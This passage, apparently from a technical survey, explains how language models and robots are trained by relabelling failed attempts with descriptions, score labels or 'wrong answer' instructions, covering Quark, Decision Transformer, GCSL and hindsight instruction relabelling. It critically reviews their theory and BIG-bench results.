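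The difference between a grade and a description matters most when every attempt fails. If a model gives eight wrong answers, they all get the same grade, so the model can't learn by comparing their grades, but each answer may have a different description. In HIGhER's grid world, a pass/fail mark carries about 0.47 bits of information on average when the agent succeeds 10% of the time. A description drawn evenly from the 240 training instructions carries 7.9 bits, although the agent benefits only from the part that helps with later instructions. Even finer grades can leave out what went wrong. Zhang, Yao and colleagues point out that two responses that meet the same share of their constraints get the same average score, even if they failed in different ways.

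Xu and colleagues tested descriptions and grades separately on simulated robot tasks. When the vision-language model only regraded attempts under the original instruction, the robot did little better than with plain GRPO. Random rewards also added little. When the team kept the attempts and their rewards but shuffled the new instructions among the groups, success at closing a microwave door fell from 94% to 0%. The gain must therefore have depended on descriptions that matched the behaviour. This is consistent with HIGhER's tolerance of errors, because its corrupted descriptions were still partly right, whereas a shuffled description may be unrelated to the attempt.

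A fine-grained grade can sometimes work as well as a description. Cideron and colleagues also tried giving the agent 0.25 points for each attribute of the chosen object that matched the instruction, and DQN then did about as well as it had with a perfect teacher. Xu and colleagues had less success with a learned score for progress towards the original task, which they attribute to their robot rarely making progress. Grades are useful when some attempts come closer to the goal than others, as is usually the case with responses to the same prompt in RLHF. For an aim such as "be helpful", a grade is often the only label available.

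## Quark and training on score labels

Developers can put a response's score in the prompt, just as they would an instruction. If a summary scores in the best fifth of all summaries, they can place a "best fifth" label before the post being summarized and train the model to produce that summary from the labelled prompt. A summary in the bottom fifth gets a "worst fifth" label. Bad responses become usable training data because each one is a correct response to its own label. After training, the developers always put the "best fifth" label in the prompt. This is hindsight relabelling with a score in place of the goal, and it needs no critic.

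### Asking for a reward

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making reward an input. Many reinforcement-learning methods predict rewards and choose actions predicted to earn high ones. Upside-down reinforcement learning takes a desired reward and a time limit as inputs and produces an action. If an agent earned 10 points over 50 steps in the past, its action at the start of that stretch becomes a training example for the command "earn 10 points in 50 steps". Any two moments in a recording define such a command, so a trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples for supervised learning. After training, the agent can be told to earn more than it ever has, in the hope that the network generalises.

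*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) applied the idea to fixed sets of recordings, using the same kind of network as GPT. Before each action, the network receives the total reward still to come in that recording. At test time, the developers enter the total they want, and the software subtracts each reward as it arrives.

A late reward hardly affects this method, because the label places the final total before the first action. Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated hopping robot by withholding all reward until the last step. On their best dataset, the score of a method that learns a value function fell from 111 to 9, where 100 is expert performance. Decision Transformer scored 107 with and without the delay.

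In another test, an agent had to pick up a key in one room to earn a reward at a door two rooms later. The training data were 10,000 recordings of random behaviour, which succeeds about 3% of the time. Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and the value-based method 13.3%. But imitating only the successful recordings gave 95.1%, so the labels added nothing there. They did help in three of four Atari games with much less data, where Decision Transformer beat imitation of every share of the recordings tested. When good attempts are scarce, the network apparently still learns something about the game from the poor ones.

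### Quark's loop

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, brought score labels to the fine-tuning of language models. Quark starts with a pool of scored responses from the original model, then repeats these steps:

1. Sort the pool by score and cut it into equal parts, usually five. Each part has its own token.
2. Train the model to predict each response from its prompt with the part's token in front, drawing equally from all parts and applying a KL penalty.
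3. Have the model write new responses with the best part's token in front of each prompt.
4. Score these responses, add them to the pool and start again.

Like RLOO, Quark treats the whole response as one action. It uses no critic or clipping. Sorting serves as a baseline, since a response's label depends on how its score compares with others. As the model improves, better responses enter the pool, so a response needs a higher score to get the best label.

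Quark sorts the whole pool of responses together, not separately for each prompt. This is reasonable for toxicity, because an insult is toxic after any prompt. It would work less well with a typical reward model, because the best fifth might fill up with mediocre responses to prompts that tend to get high scores. RLOO and GRPO avoid this by comparing responses to the same prompt.

### Toxicity, sentiment and repetition

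Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to avoid toxic text, using scores from Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. In separate runs, they trained it to write with a positive or a negative tone, using scores from a sentiment classifier. They ran PPO on the same tasks for comparison.

| Measure | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxic continuation among 25 | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
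| The same, for story prompts unlike those in training | 61.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Positive continuations of negative prompts (aim: positive) | 0.0% | 43.1% | 46.6% |
| Positive continuations of positive prompts (aim: negative) | 99.1% | 32.2% | 27.5% |

Quark's lead over PPO is consistent but small, and the detectors that supplied the rewards also measured the results. Human judges saw less of a difference in toxicity. On prompts like those in training, they picked each method's text as less toxic in 12% of comparisons. On story prompts, they picked Quark's in 15% and PPO's in 8%. They found Quark's text more fluent in both settings. The 2022 experiment therefore showed that a simpler method could match PPO when training a small model toward an easily measured goal, but it didn't test a reward model trained on human preferences.

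In the repetition experiment, 69% of two-token sequences were repeats when a smaller GPT-2 always chose the most likely next token. Quark, with a reward for varied text, cut this to 40%. Unlikelihood training, which directly penalises repeated tokens, cut it to 24%, and combining the two methods cut it to 19%. Scoring the whole text therefore reduced repetition less than penalising individual tokens, but using both reduced it further. The experiment did not include PPO.

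Lu and colleagues also tested which parts of the loop mattered. Training on the best fifth alone reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 3.5% to 1.4%, but made the text much less varied and less fluent. They suspect that the model overfitted to a small set of responses. The worse responses, kept apart by their labels, seem to have helped preserve its general writing ability. Sampling new responses with randomly chosen labels instead of the best one led to much more toxic text.

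### What the label does to the probabilities

Suppose the model learns the labelled data perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, given label $\ell$, is

$$p(y\mid x,\ell) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,p(\ell\mid x,y)}{p(\ell\mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every response to the prompt, so conditioning multiplies each response's old probability by its chance of earning the label, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

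Suppose a model writes one of three responses, each with a fixed chance of earning the top label. Multiplying the model's probability of writing a response by that response's chance of earning the top label gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.08 for C. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.26, gives the model's probabilities after one round of training.

| Response | Chance of top label | Probability at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
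|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Overall chance of top label | | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

After one round, the model still writes B more often than C, because it started out writing B three times as often and C is only twice as likely to earn the label. A second round multiplies their probabilities by the same chances of earning the label, which puts C ahead. After enough rounds, the model would write almost only C.

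The same rule applies to single tokens, and there it assigns credit. Let $s$ be the text so far and $a$ the next token:

$$\pi(a\mid s,\ell) = \pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{p(\ell\mid s,a)}{p(\ell\mid s)}$$

If the reward is 1 for the top label and 0 otherwise, the fraction is the value after the token divided by the value before it. Suppose B and C both begin with "First" and A begins with another word. The chance of the top label is 0.26 before the model writes anything and 0.50 after "First", so conditioning on that label multiplies the probability of "First" by 1.92, from 0.40 to 0.77. The token that later distinguishes B from C has its own factor. These values are implicit in how often each token appears under each label and are never computed directly, so a model needs many responses to learn them accurately.

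Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out how much one round raises the success rate. When the model chooses once among whole responses, the relative gain equals the variance of the responses' chances of success divided by the square of their average chance. In the example this is 0.0504 / 0.0676, or about 0.75, which matches the rise from 0.26 to 0.45. For longer sequences of choices, the corresponding quantity gives a minimum gain at each state.

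The gain from one round of conditioning can be tiny. In Russo's example, two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the gain from always choosing the better action. As with the reward models that Razin and colleagues studied, ranking the options correctly isn't enough if their chances of success barely differ.

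Russo also shows that training on successes updates the model in the same direction as REINFORCE, provided that the model writes fresh responses for every update. If developers instead take many steps on one batch, REINFORCE would need a correction for old data, while training on successes keeps moving the model towards the target that the batch defines.

### Lucky scores

A score label doesn't record whether the outcome was due to luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes an agent that can choose a guaranteed 1 point or a gamble that sometimes gives 1 point but loses 2.5 on average. If the training data contain all the options equally often, an agent asked for 1 point gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data won't help, because the training examples that match the request never include the gamble's losses.

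Text generation has deterministic transitions, since each chosen token is simply added to the text. But Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) show in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that the guarantee of a near-optimal policy also requires nearly deterministic rewards. Human ratings don't meet this condition. For example, a model might write a plain summary half the time and a jokey one the other half, with each summary it writes going to one rater. Every rater would give the plain summary 6 out of 7, while one in five would give the jokey one 7 and the rest would give it 1. If the top label means a 7, the model conditioned on that label writes only the jokey summary, and its average rating falls from 4.1 to 2.2.

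The remedy is to label with the expected score instead of the observed one, as Schmidhuber had already suggested for random environments. Paster and colleagues group recordings so that the groups reflect the agent's choices and not its luck, then label each recording with its group's average. In the puzzle game 2048, this raised the best result from 0.57 to 0.81, where 1 is the maximum. For text, developers could average several ratings of each response. Alternatively, Russo suggests converting each rating to a probability of success and drawing a pass/fail label with that probability. In the example, a rating of 6 would pass five times in six, and conditioning on a pass would raise the plain summary's share from 50% to 81%.

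A fixed reward model also removes this kind of luck, because it gives the same response the same score every time. Selecting responses above a cut-off can then only raise a prompt's average score. The reward model may still be wrong, and conditioning on a high label will favour responses that it overrates. Luck still matters in dialogue, which Paster and colleagues name among the tasks where these methods may fail.

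A little randomness need not do much harm. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the learned policies and their values change continuously as a deterministic environment becomes slightly random. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples of large losses at low levels of randomness, but in these the requested reward also becomes rarer as the randomness shrinks.

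### Missing successes and mixed data

The requested score must also appear in the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a task with deterministic outcomes in which learning the better opening move from score labels takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ recordings, where $H$ is the number of steps. That is 10 billion recordings for 20 steps. A method that learns values can combine good parts of different recordings, but labelling whole recordings favours only those that were good throughout. If the requested score is not in the data, the network has to extrapolate, which Decision Transformer did successfully in some Atari games.

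This limit applies fully to text. If a model fails a mathematics problem every time, all its attempts have the same label, and conditioning on that label changes nothing. Sorting the attempts into fifths by score doesn't help, because the order among equal scores is arbitrary. Score labels therefore help with delayed rewards but not with rare ones, which is the reverse of what hindsight experience replay does for a robot.

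In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) found a problem that persists even with unlimited data. When an agent practises several goals, training pools the attempts and relabels them by outcome. This first averages the agent's policies for the different goals, then reweights the average towards each goal. Reweighting always raises the reward, but averaging can lower it by more. In one example with two goals, a round of training lowered the reward by 13%. On a standard set of robotics tasks, correcting for the averaging improved the median result by only 3%, but by 62% when some goals were much more common than others.

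Eysenbach and colleagues also show that the problem disappears if the agent always pursues the same goal while collecting data. Quark comes close to this by sampling only with the best label, which may explain why random labels did so badly. But Quark still averages over earlier versions of the model, because old responses stay in the pool. If the pool in the three-response example held equal numbers of responses from the original model and from the model after one round, the model would still improve in the next round, but more slowly, with probabilities of 0.12, 0.43 and 0.46 instead of 0.05, 0.41 and 0.54.

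Russo proves that a round of exact conditioning on a fixed test of success never lowers the success rate. For text, there is no extra penalty for the model drifting into unfamiliar states, because the successful responses contain exactly the states that the conditioned model will visit. Real training only approximates exact conditioning. Russo left open how repeated rounds converge, which *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies.

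### Newer uses of score labels

*RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) combines score labels with GRPO to keep the attempts in each group varied. A model fine-tuned on perfect demonstrations may write nearly the same thing every time, which leaves GRPO little to compare. The method first fine-tunes the model on successes marked with a high-reward token and failures marked with a low-reward token. During reinforcement learning, each attempt in a group gets one of the two tokens at random, so the model is prompted to do worse on some attempts.

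They tested this on tasks that require a series of correct calls to software tools over several turns. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Fine-tuning before GRPO | Labels during GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | No | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Successes only | Yes | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Labelled successes and failures | No | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Labelled successes and failures | Yes | 85.00% | 48.75% |

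Most of the gain came from the fine-tuning stage, which also used more varied data, so the labels may not account for all of it. Using labels during GRPO without first teaching the model what they meant did not help. The percentages are based on 80 test tasks, so the final improvement is nine tasks for Qwen and two for Llama. Deliberate failures are most useful when the model would otherwise succeed every time, and they provide no contrast on a problem that it always fails.

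Robotics researchers have applied labels to single actions instead of whole episodes. *π\*0.6* (2025) presents a robot model that takes as input a yes/no label for whether an action's estimated advantage was high enough. According to *ExToken* (2026), training first fits a value function to recorded attempts, then uses its estimates to label the actions. A good movement in a failed attempt can now get a good label, and a value averaged over many attempts is less sensitive to luck. However, the method again requires a critic.

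Another way to make the label more informative is to write it in words. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model to write responses conditioned on written feedback, first on a fixed dataset and then on its own new attempts.

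## Hindsight instruction relabelling

Developers can also write a grade as an ordinary instruction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced a method for this in 2023 called hindsight instruction relabelling (HIR). HIR first asks a model for a correct answer to a question. If the answer is wrong, HIR changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem" and trains the model to give the same answer to the new instruction. They wanted the model to learn from its failures through simple supervised learning, without a critic or a KL penalty.

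In HIR, the instruction corresponds to a robot's goal. HIR uses the reward in the paper's formal description only to determine which instruction an answer has fulfilled, and does not train the model to maximise it.

### Goal-conditioned supervised learning

HIR is closer to a later robotics method, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), than to hindsight experience replay. In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used GCSL to train simulated robots without a value function or recalculated rewards. They reasoned that an attempt that misses its target still demonstrates how to reach the place where it ended up, so the policy can imitate it as if an expert had performed it for that other goal.

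The policy first pursues a randomly chosen goal for $T$ steps. GCSL then takes any two moments in the recording, $t$ and $t+h$, and turns the action at the first into an example of how to reach the state at the second in $h$ steps. An episode of 50 steps contains 1,225 such pairs. Training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible by maximising

$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t,\ g = s_{t+h},\ h)$$

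averaged over all the pairs, and the improved policy then collects new attempts. Old attempts stay in the data.

A clumsy attempt counts as expert behaviour only because GCSL defines success as being at the goal when time runs out. A robot that wanders around the room before arriving still succeeds fully. Its route would be a bad example to copy if speed mattered, although the routes the robots learned were fairly direct.

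Ghosh and colleagues proved that imitation of this kind is related to reaching the intended goals. Let $J(\pi)$ be the probability that the policy reaches the goal it was given, and let $J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi)$ be the imitation objective, with each attempt relabelled by its final state. Then

$$J(\pi) \ge J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi) - 4T(T-1)\alpha^2 + C$$

where $C$ does not depend on the new policy, and $\alpha$ is the largest share of probability that the new policy has moved between actions in any one situation. With 50 steps, $4T(T-1)$ is 9,800. Moving 1% of the probability therefore costs 0.98, when $J$ itself cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only for very small updates.

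A second theorem covers environments where each action has only one possible outcome, as in text generation. It requires the data-collecting policy to have some chance of taking every action. If a trained policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best fit to the relabelled data in every situation, its success rate is less than $\varepsilon T$ below the best possible, where $T$ is the number of steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 50 steps, the gap is less than five percentage points. A language model technically meets the condition because it gives every token some probability, but in practice it will never sample most of the responses it could write.

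Neither theorem guarantees that each round of relabelling and imitation improves the policy. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that repeated rounds can make a policy steadily worse. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, however, learning was much slower when all the data came from a fixed policy than when fresh attempts were collected during training.

Those experiments covered five simulated tasks: moving between rooms, pushing an object, landing a spacecraft, opening a door and manipulating an object with a robotic hand. GCSL did at least as well as PPO and a recent algorithm with hindsight experience replay on every task except opening the door, where PPO was slightly ahead. It led by a wide margin on the pushing and robotic hand tasks. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that GCSL explores only through the randomness of its own policy, and HIR has the same limitation.

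### Sampling and relabelling

HIR alternates between two phases. In the sampling phase, the model receives questions from the training set with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". It samples answers at a temperature of 1, so it picks each token with the probability it assigns to that token. In the training phase, a script checks each answer and keeps the instruction if the answer is right. If not, the script replaces "correct" with "wrong". The model trains on the stored answers for ten passes and then samples again.

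One of the paper's questions lists fruits and musical instruments, including a blackberry and a violin, and asks how many are fruits. The right answer is 6. Suppose the model gives four answers.

| Answer | Result of the check | Instruction stored with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Wrong | Generate a wrong answer to this problem |
| 6 | Right | Generate a correct answer to this problem |
| 8 | Wrong | Generate a wrong answer to this problem |
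| 7 | Wrong | Generate a wrong answer to this problem |

A method that imitates only successes would keep the second row and discard the others. HIR trains on all four, because 7 and 8 are good responses to a request for a wrong answer. Developers always ask for a correct answer when they test the model.

Training on the first row makes 7 more probable after the "wrong" instruction, but the effect after the "correct" instruction is less certain because the same network handles both. 7 may become less probable after "correct" if the network has learned how the instructions differ, or more probable after both if its output depends little on the instruction.

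### The loss

HIR minimises the sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{supervised}} + \alpha L_{\text{contrastive}} + \beta L_{\text{entropy}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a weight, unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the bound above. Zhang, Liu and colleagues set this weight to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.001.

The supervised term is the usual loss for imitating a text. For question $x$, answer $y$ and relabelled instruction $u^*$, it is

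$$L_{\text{supervised}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid u^*, x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$.

The contrastive term is meant to stop the model from giving the same answer whatever the instruction. It takes a batch of $n$ stored examples and compares how probable each answer is after its own question and instruction with how probable it is after everyone else's:

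$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid u_i, x_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(y_i \mid u_k, x_k)}$$

Suppose a batch contains only the first two rows of the table, and the model gives 7 a probability of 0.3 after the "wrong" instruction and 0.4 after the "correct" one. The contrastive term for 7 is −log(0.3/0.7), or 0.85. If the probability after "correct" falls to 0.1, the term drops to 0.29, so minimising it can directly train the model not to give 7 as the correct answer.

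But it can do so only if the batch also contains the fruit question with the "correct" instruction, which requires the model to have answered that question correctly at some point. The batches held 64 examples, presumably about many different questions, so most comparisons would teach the model that 7 belongs with the fruit question rather than another one, but not whether 7 is the right answer.

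The entropy term keeps the model's choices varied, so that it doesn't settle on one answer before it has tried others. For each token it adds

$$L_{\text{entropy}} = \sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$$

over every token $v$ that the model could choose. The sum is close to zero when the model is nearly certain and more negative when it spreads its probability widely, so minimising it favours variety. Label smoothing has a similar effect. Instead of training the model to give the recorded token a probability of 1, it reserves a fifth of the target for the rest of the vocabulary.

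HIR also trains on the ends of answers. It picks a random position, gives the model everything before it, and chooses an instruction according to how good the rest is. Zhang, Liu and colleagues compare this with robotics methods that relabel every step, and present it as a way to give denser feedback. In their experiments, though, the script judged only the final answer, so every ending had the same label as the whole response. The example answers they print are also very short, such as "(C)" or "6". There was hardly any delay between the first token and the reward, so the experiments provide little evidence about how to assign credit within a long response.

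### Results on BIG-bench

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested HIR on 12 reasoning tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Ten are multiple-choice, and the other two are counting objects and sorting words alphabetically. Their main model was FLAN-T5-large, which Google had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Their code handles one task at a time, training the model on 80% of the questions and testing it on the rest.

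Each baseline used the known answers differently. PPO received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Filtered imitation, called Final-Answer RL in the paper, used the same code and settings as HIR but discarded wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning trained on the correct answers themselves. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly. The averages in the last row are calculated from the figures above them.

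| Task | Untrained | PPO | Filtered imitation | HIR | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking 3 shuffled objects | 29.3 | 35.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Tracking 5 shuffled objects | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 61.2 | 17.0 |
| Tracking 7 shuffled objects | 6.6 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 42.6 | 13.4 |
| Logical deduction, 3 objects | 33.3 | 57.0 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 90.0 |
| Logical deduction, 5 objects | 44.0 | 44.0 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 61.0 |
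| Logical deduction, 7 objects | 49.3 | 43.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Date understanding | 35.1 | 90.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| Object counting | 31.0 | 33.0 | 56.7 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Geometric shapes | 9.7 | 11.0 | 66.7 | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| Penguins in a table | 46.7 | 50.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Reasoning about coloured objects | 20.0 | 30.0 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 90.0 |
| Word sorting | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 24.7 |
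| Average | 26.8 | 34.7 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 64.1 |

HIR's average is 33 points above PPO's and 11.5 above that of filtered imitation. (The paper's introduction gives similar figures but attaches them to the wrong methods.)

The gap over PPO is poor evidence for relabelling. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings for PPO on one task and used the best one for every task. Its learning rate was the lowest of the four they tried, so a lower one might have worked better. They also left only two of the model's layers unfrozen for PPO, and they describe its performance as unsatisfactory. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, used a learning rate a hundred times lower with larger models. When they rewarded only the final answer, PPO scored just two to four points below repeated filtered imitation on school mathematics.

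The comparison with filtered imitation is much fairer, since the two methods differed only in how they handled wrong answers. But more than half of HIR's 11.5-point average lead comes from two tasks, tracking five and seven shuffled objects. On the other ten tasks, HIR leads filtered imitation by an average of 6 points and trails supervised fine-tuning by 3.

The results on the two tracking tasks are also the strangest in the table. Each question describes a series of swaps, such as people exchanging coloured balls, and asks who ends up with what. Fine-tuning on the correct answers scored 100% with three objects but only 17% with five, below the 20% expected from guessing. HIR scored 61% with five objects, using feedback that revealed only whether each answer was right. Its advantage can't have come from more information about the answers, so it must have come from something about the training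 itself.

Chance may also have played a part. With the smaller FLAN-T5-base, HIR scored 36.8% with five objects and 68.3% with seven, so the ranking of both the tasks and the models reversed. The tables give one figure per task with no margin of error, and repeated runs might have produced quite different numbers. Across all 12 tasks, HIR improved the smaller model's average by 43 points, but the paper gives no filtered imitation result for that model, so relabelling may account for only a little of this gain.

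The team also removed parts of HIR one at a time on three tasks. The last row, from the main results, gives the scores for filtering out wrong answers instead of relabelling them.

| Version | Geometric shapes | Tracking 3 shuffled objects | Logical deduction, 3 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HIR | 90.3 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| No training on the ends of answers | 86.1 | 100.0 | 75.0 |
| No entropy term | 47.2 | 100.0 | 48.3 |
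| No label smoothing | 84.7 | 100.0 | 23.3 |
| Filtered imitation | 66.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 |

Removing the entropy term lowered scores by 43 points on both geometric shapes and logical deduction. Discarding the failures lowered them by 24 and 5 points respectively. Without label smoothing, the model scored lower on logical deduction than it had before any training. HIR's scores thus depend at least as much on keeping the model's outputs varied as on relabelling. The team did not test HIR without the contrastive term, which is designed to make the model attend to the instruction.

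### Feedback from an answer key

The paper presents HIR as an alternative to RLHF, but the script, not a person, judged each answer by comparing it with the one in the dataset. Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and call their main baseline PPO instead of RLHF because the data contained no human feedback.

Using an answer key avoids most of the difficulties of learning from preferences. The key is consistent, while human judges often disagree with one another. There is also no learned reward model whose errors the model could exploit to raise its reward. Finally, the key draws a fixed line between correct and wrong answers, which preferences between two stories or two summaries don't provide.

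For RLHF, Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest putting a response's rank into the instruction. If the reward model ranks a response at about the 75th percentile, the new instruction could ask for an answer "that ranks about 75% in training data". This is Quark's score label expressed in words. They did not test the idea, and in the published version they acknowledge that open-ended requests, such as a story about a frog, would need either a reward model trained on human preferences or human feedback during training. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that HIR helps models give people responses they prefer.

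The experiments also tested instruction following only narrowly. The model saw two instructions during training, and only one of them mattered in the tests. The tests do not show whether it would follow a request for three sentences or a formal tone.

### When every sampled answer is wrong

HIR's training data don't show what a correct answer to a question looks like if every sampled answer is wrong. This happens most on hard questions, where HIR should help most because it is meant to make use of failures. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions eight times and is right 2% of the time. All eight answers are wrong for 85% of the questions, because $0.98^8 = 0.85$. The 8,000 answers include about 160 correct ones, spread over about 149 questions, and filtered imitation would train on the same 160. For the other 851 questions, HIR has only wrong answers, each stored with a request for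 a wrong answer.

Eysenbach and colleagues' analysis makes this objection more precise. They consider an agent with two tasks, maximising reward and minimising it, that always pursues the first while collecting data. HIR fits this description because it always samples with an instruction to answer correctly. The supervised loss then splits into one part for each task. The part for maximising reward is imitation with each action weighted by its reward. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is exactly filtered imitation.

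A model with separate weights for each instruction would therefore learn nothing about correct answers from its failures. Any benefit has to come from weights that the two instructions share, and this sharing is also the best reply to the objection. The model can learn the difference between "correct" and "wrong" from the 149 questions with at least one correct answer, and it may then apply that distinction to the other 851. Training on wrong answers might also lead the model to use more of the information in each question, because it can't reliably avoid the right answer without some information about what that answer is.

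At a 2% success rate, however, the model needs almost no knowledge to avoid the right answer. If it answers as it did before, it still satisfies the "wrong" instruction 98% of the time, so training does little to teach it the difference between right and wrong answers.

A wrong answer is more informative when there are few options. In a question with seven options, each wrong answer rules out one, so six different wrong answers identify the right one. The rounds of sampling give the model many chances to rule options out. But when the task is to sort a list of words, a wrong answer rules out only one of many possible orders.

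The BIG-bench results fit this pattern. The best evidence for transfer is the task of tracking seven objects, where the untrained model scored 6.6%. If it succeeded equally rarely during training and gave four answers to each question per round, as the listed settings suggest, all four would be wrong for 76% of the questions in the first round. Filtered imitation reached 10.0%, while HIR reached 42.6%. But the model could also have benefited from ruling out options, since the task is multiple-choice, and the doubts about chance described above also apply.

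Word sorting comes closest to the conditions in the objection. The untrained model was right 1.1% of the time, so on the same assumptions, all four answers would be wrong for 96% of the questions. Keeping the failures did not help on this task, as HIR and filtered imitation both finished at 3.4%. Fine-tuning on the correct answers reached 24.7%. With the smaller model, HIR lowered the score from 1.3% to 0.5%.

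Another experiment in the published version also supports the idea that the meaning of an instruction can transfer. For object counting, it replaced "wrong" with a description of the error. If the model answers 7 and the right answer is 6, the new instruction is to give a wrong answer that can be corrected by subtracting 1. Accuracy rose from 65% to 92%, compared with 70% from supervised fine-tuning.

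To follow such instructions on many questions, the model has to work out the right count and then adjust it, so learning to give the requested wrong answer also helps it give the right one. The new labels also remove the original problem, even when all eight attempts fail, because a wrong answer and the size of its error together determine the right answer. However, the script can calculate the error only if it has the right answer, in which case developers could train on that answer directly. The result shows that failures with informative labels can be very useful, but not that a model can learn as much when it is told only that it failed.

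### Later tests of right and wrong labels

The nearest replications come from a group that includes Pieter Abbeel, who also co-wrote the HIR paper. In *A Study on Improving Reasoning in Language Models*, Du, Havrilla and colleagues (2023) tested small models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on correct responses alone often worked better than training on all responses, labelled by reward. Most of the BIG-bench tasks are multiple-choice, like CommonsenseQA, so question format can't fully explain why the results differ from HIR's.

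Havrilla and colleagues then tried more detailed labels on GSM8K, one for each step of a solution, using the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They took solutions from a model already improved by repeated filtered imitation, and had that model finish each solution several times from the end of each step. They labelled a step "[GOOD]" if at least half of these attempts reached the right answer, and "[BAD]" otherwise. They trained the new model on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and at test time asked it for a "[GOOD]" step every time.

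| Training | Solved on the first try, 7B | Solved on the first try, 13B | Solved at least once in 96 tries, 7B | Solved at least once in 96 tries, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41% | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| "[GOOD]" and "[BAD]" labels | 45% | 51% | 73% | 83% |
| Repeated filtered imitation | 48% | 53% | 80% | 88% |

The labelled failures did not help the models solve problems they could not solve before. The models did worst with an equal mix of good and bad labels and improved as the share of good labels rose. At a 2% success rate, HIR would train on about 49 wrong answers for every correct one unless developers rebalanced the data.

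Havrilla and colleagues also let the trained model choose its own labels. It often wrote "[BAD]" and then continued with valid steps that led to the right answer. They concluded that the model had not learned what the labels meant, which is evidence against the idea that "correct" and "wrong" will transfer between questions.

The labelling rule may also explain some of these cases. If the model solves a hard problem 30% of the time, even a faultless first step will usually be labelled "[BAD]", because fewer than half of the continuations succeed. A model that writes "[BAD]" before a valid step may therefore be reproducing its training data. This would still be a weakness of the method, since the labels would partly reflect the problem's difficulty instead of the step's quality.

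These experiments differ from HIR in ways that could matter. Havrilla and colleagues trained on a fixed set of solutions, and they do not mention using a contrastive term. Their models also started with a success rate of over 40%, so filtered imitation already had plenty of correct solutions to learn from. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning From Failure* that failures are more useful when successes are scarce. They fine-tuned models to act as agents on mathematics and question-answering tasks, and marked each example as a success or a failure. Including the failures improved the results, particularly when there was little data.

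Other work suggests that models can learn a great deal from wrong answers if training uses them as examples of what to avoid. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) identifies a critical phase of training in which each additional wrong answer raises accuracy ten times as much as each additional right one. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that including incorrect reasoning in the training data helps models on unfamiliar kinds of problem. HIR's supervised term makes a wrong answer more probable in one context but does not directly train the model to avoid it in another, so the model has to infer that the answer is unsuitable there.

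Small models may be bad at this kind of inference. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) gave instruction-tuned models a tool call that had just failed, together with the error message, and measured how likely they were to repeat the call. Among a fixed set of options, the probability of repeating it rose from 0.06 to 0.54. All six models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) became more likely to repeat their failures, in both tool use and program repair.

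When Gumaan replaced the exact call with a description of what went wrong, 76% of the effect disappeared. The models seem to have been copying text from the prompt despite the message that it had failed. The experiment involved no training, so it is only indirect evidence about HIR. But it shows that a label meaning "failure" can influence a small model less than the failed text does, and HIR depends on the label having more influence.

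### Later use

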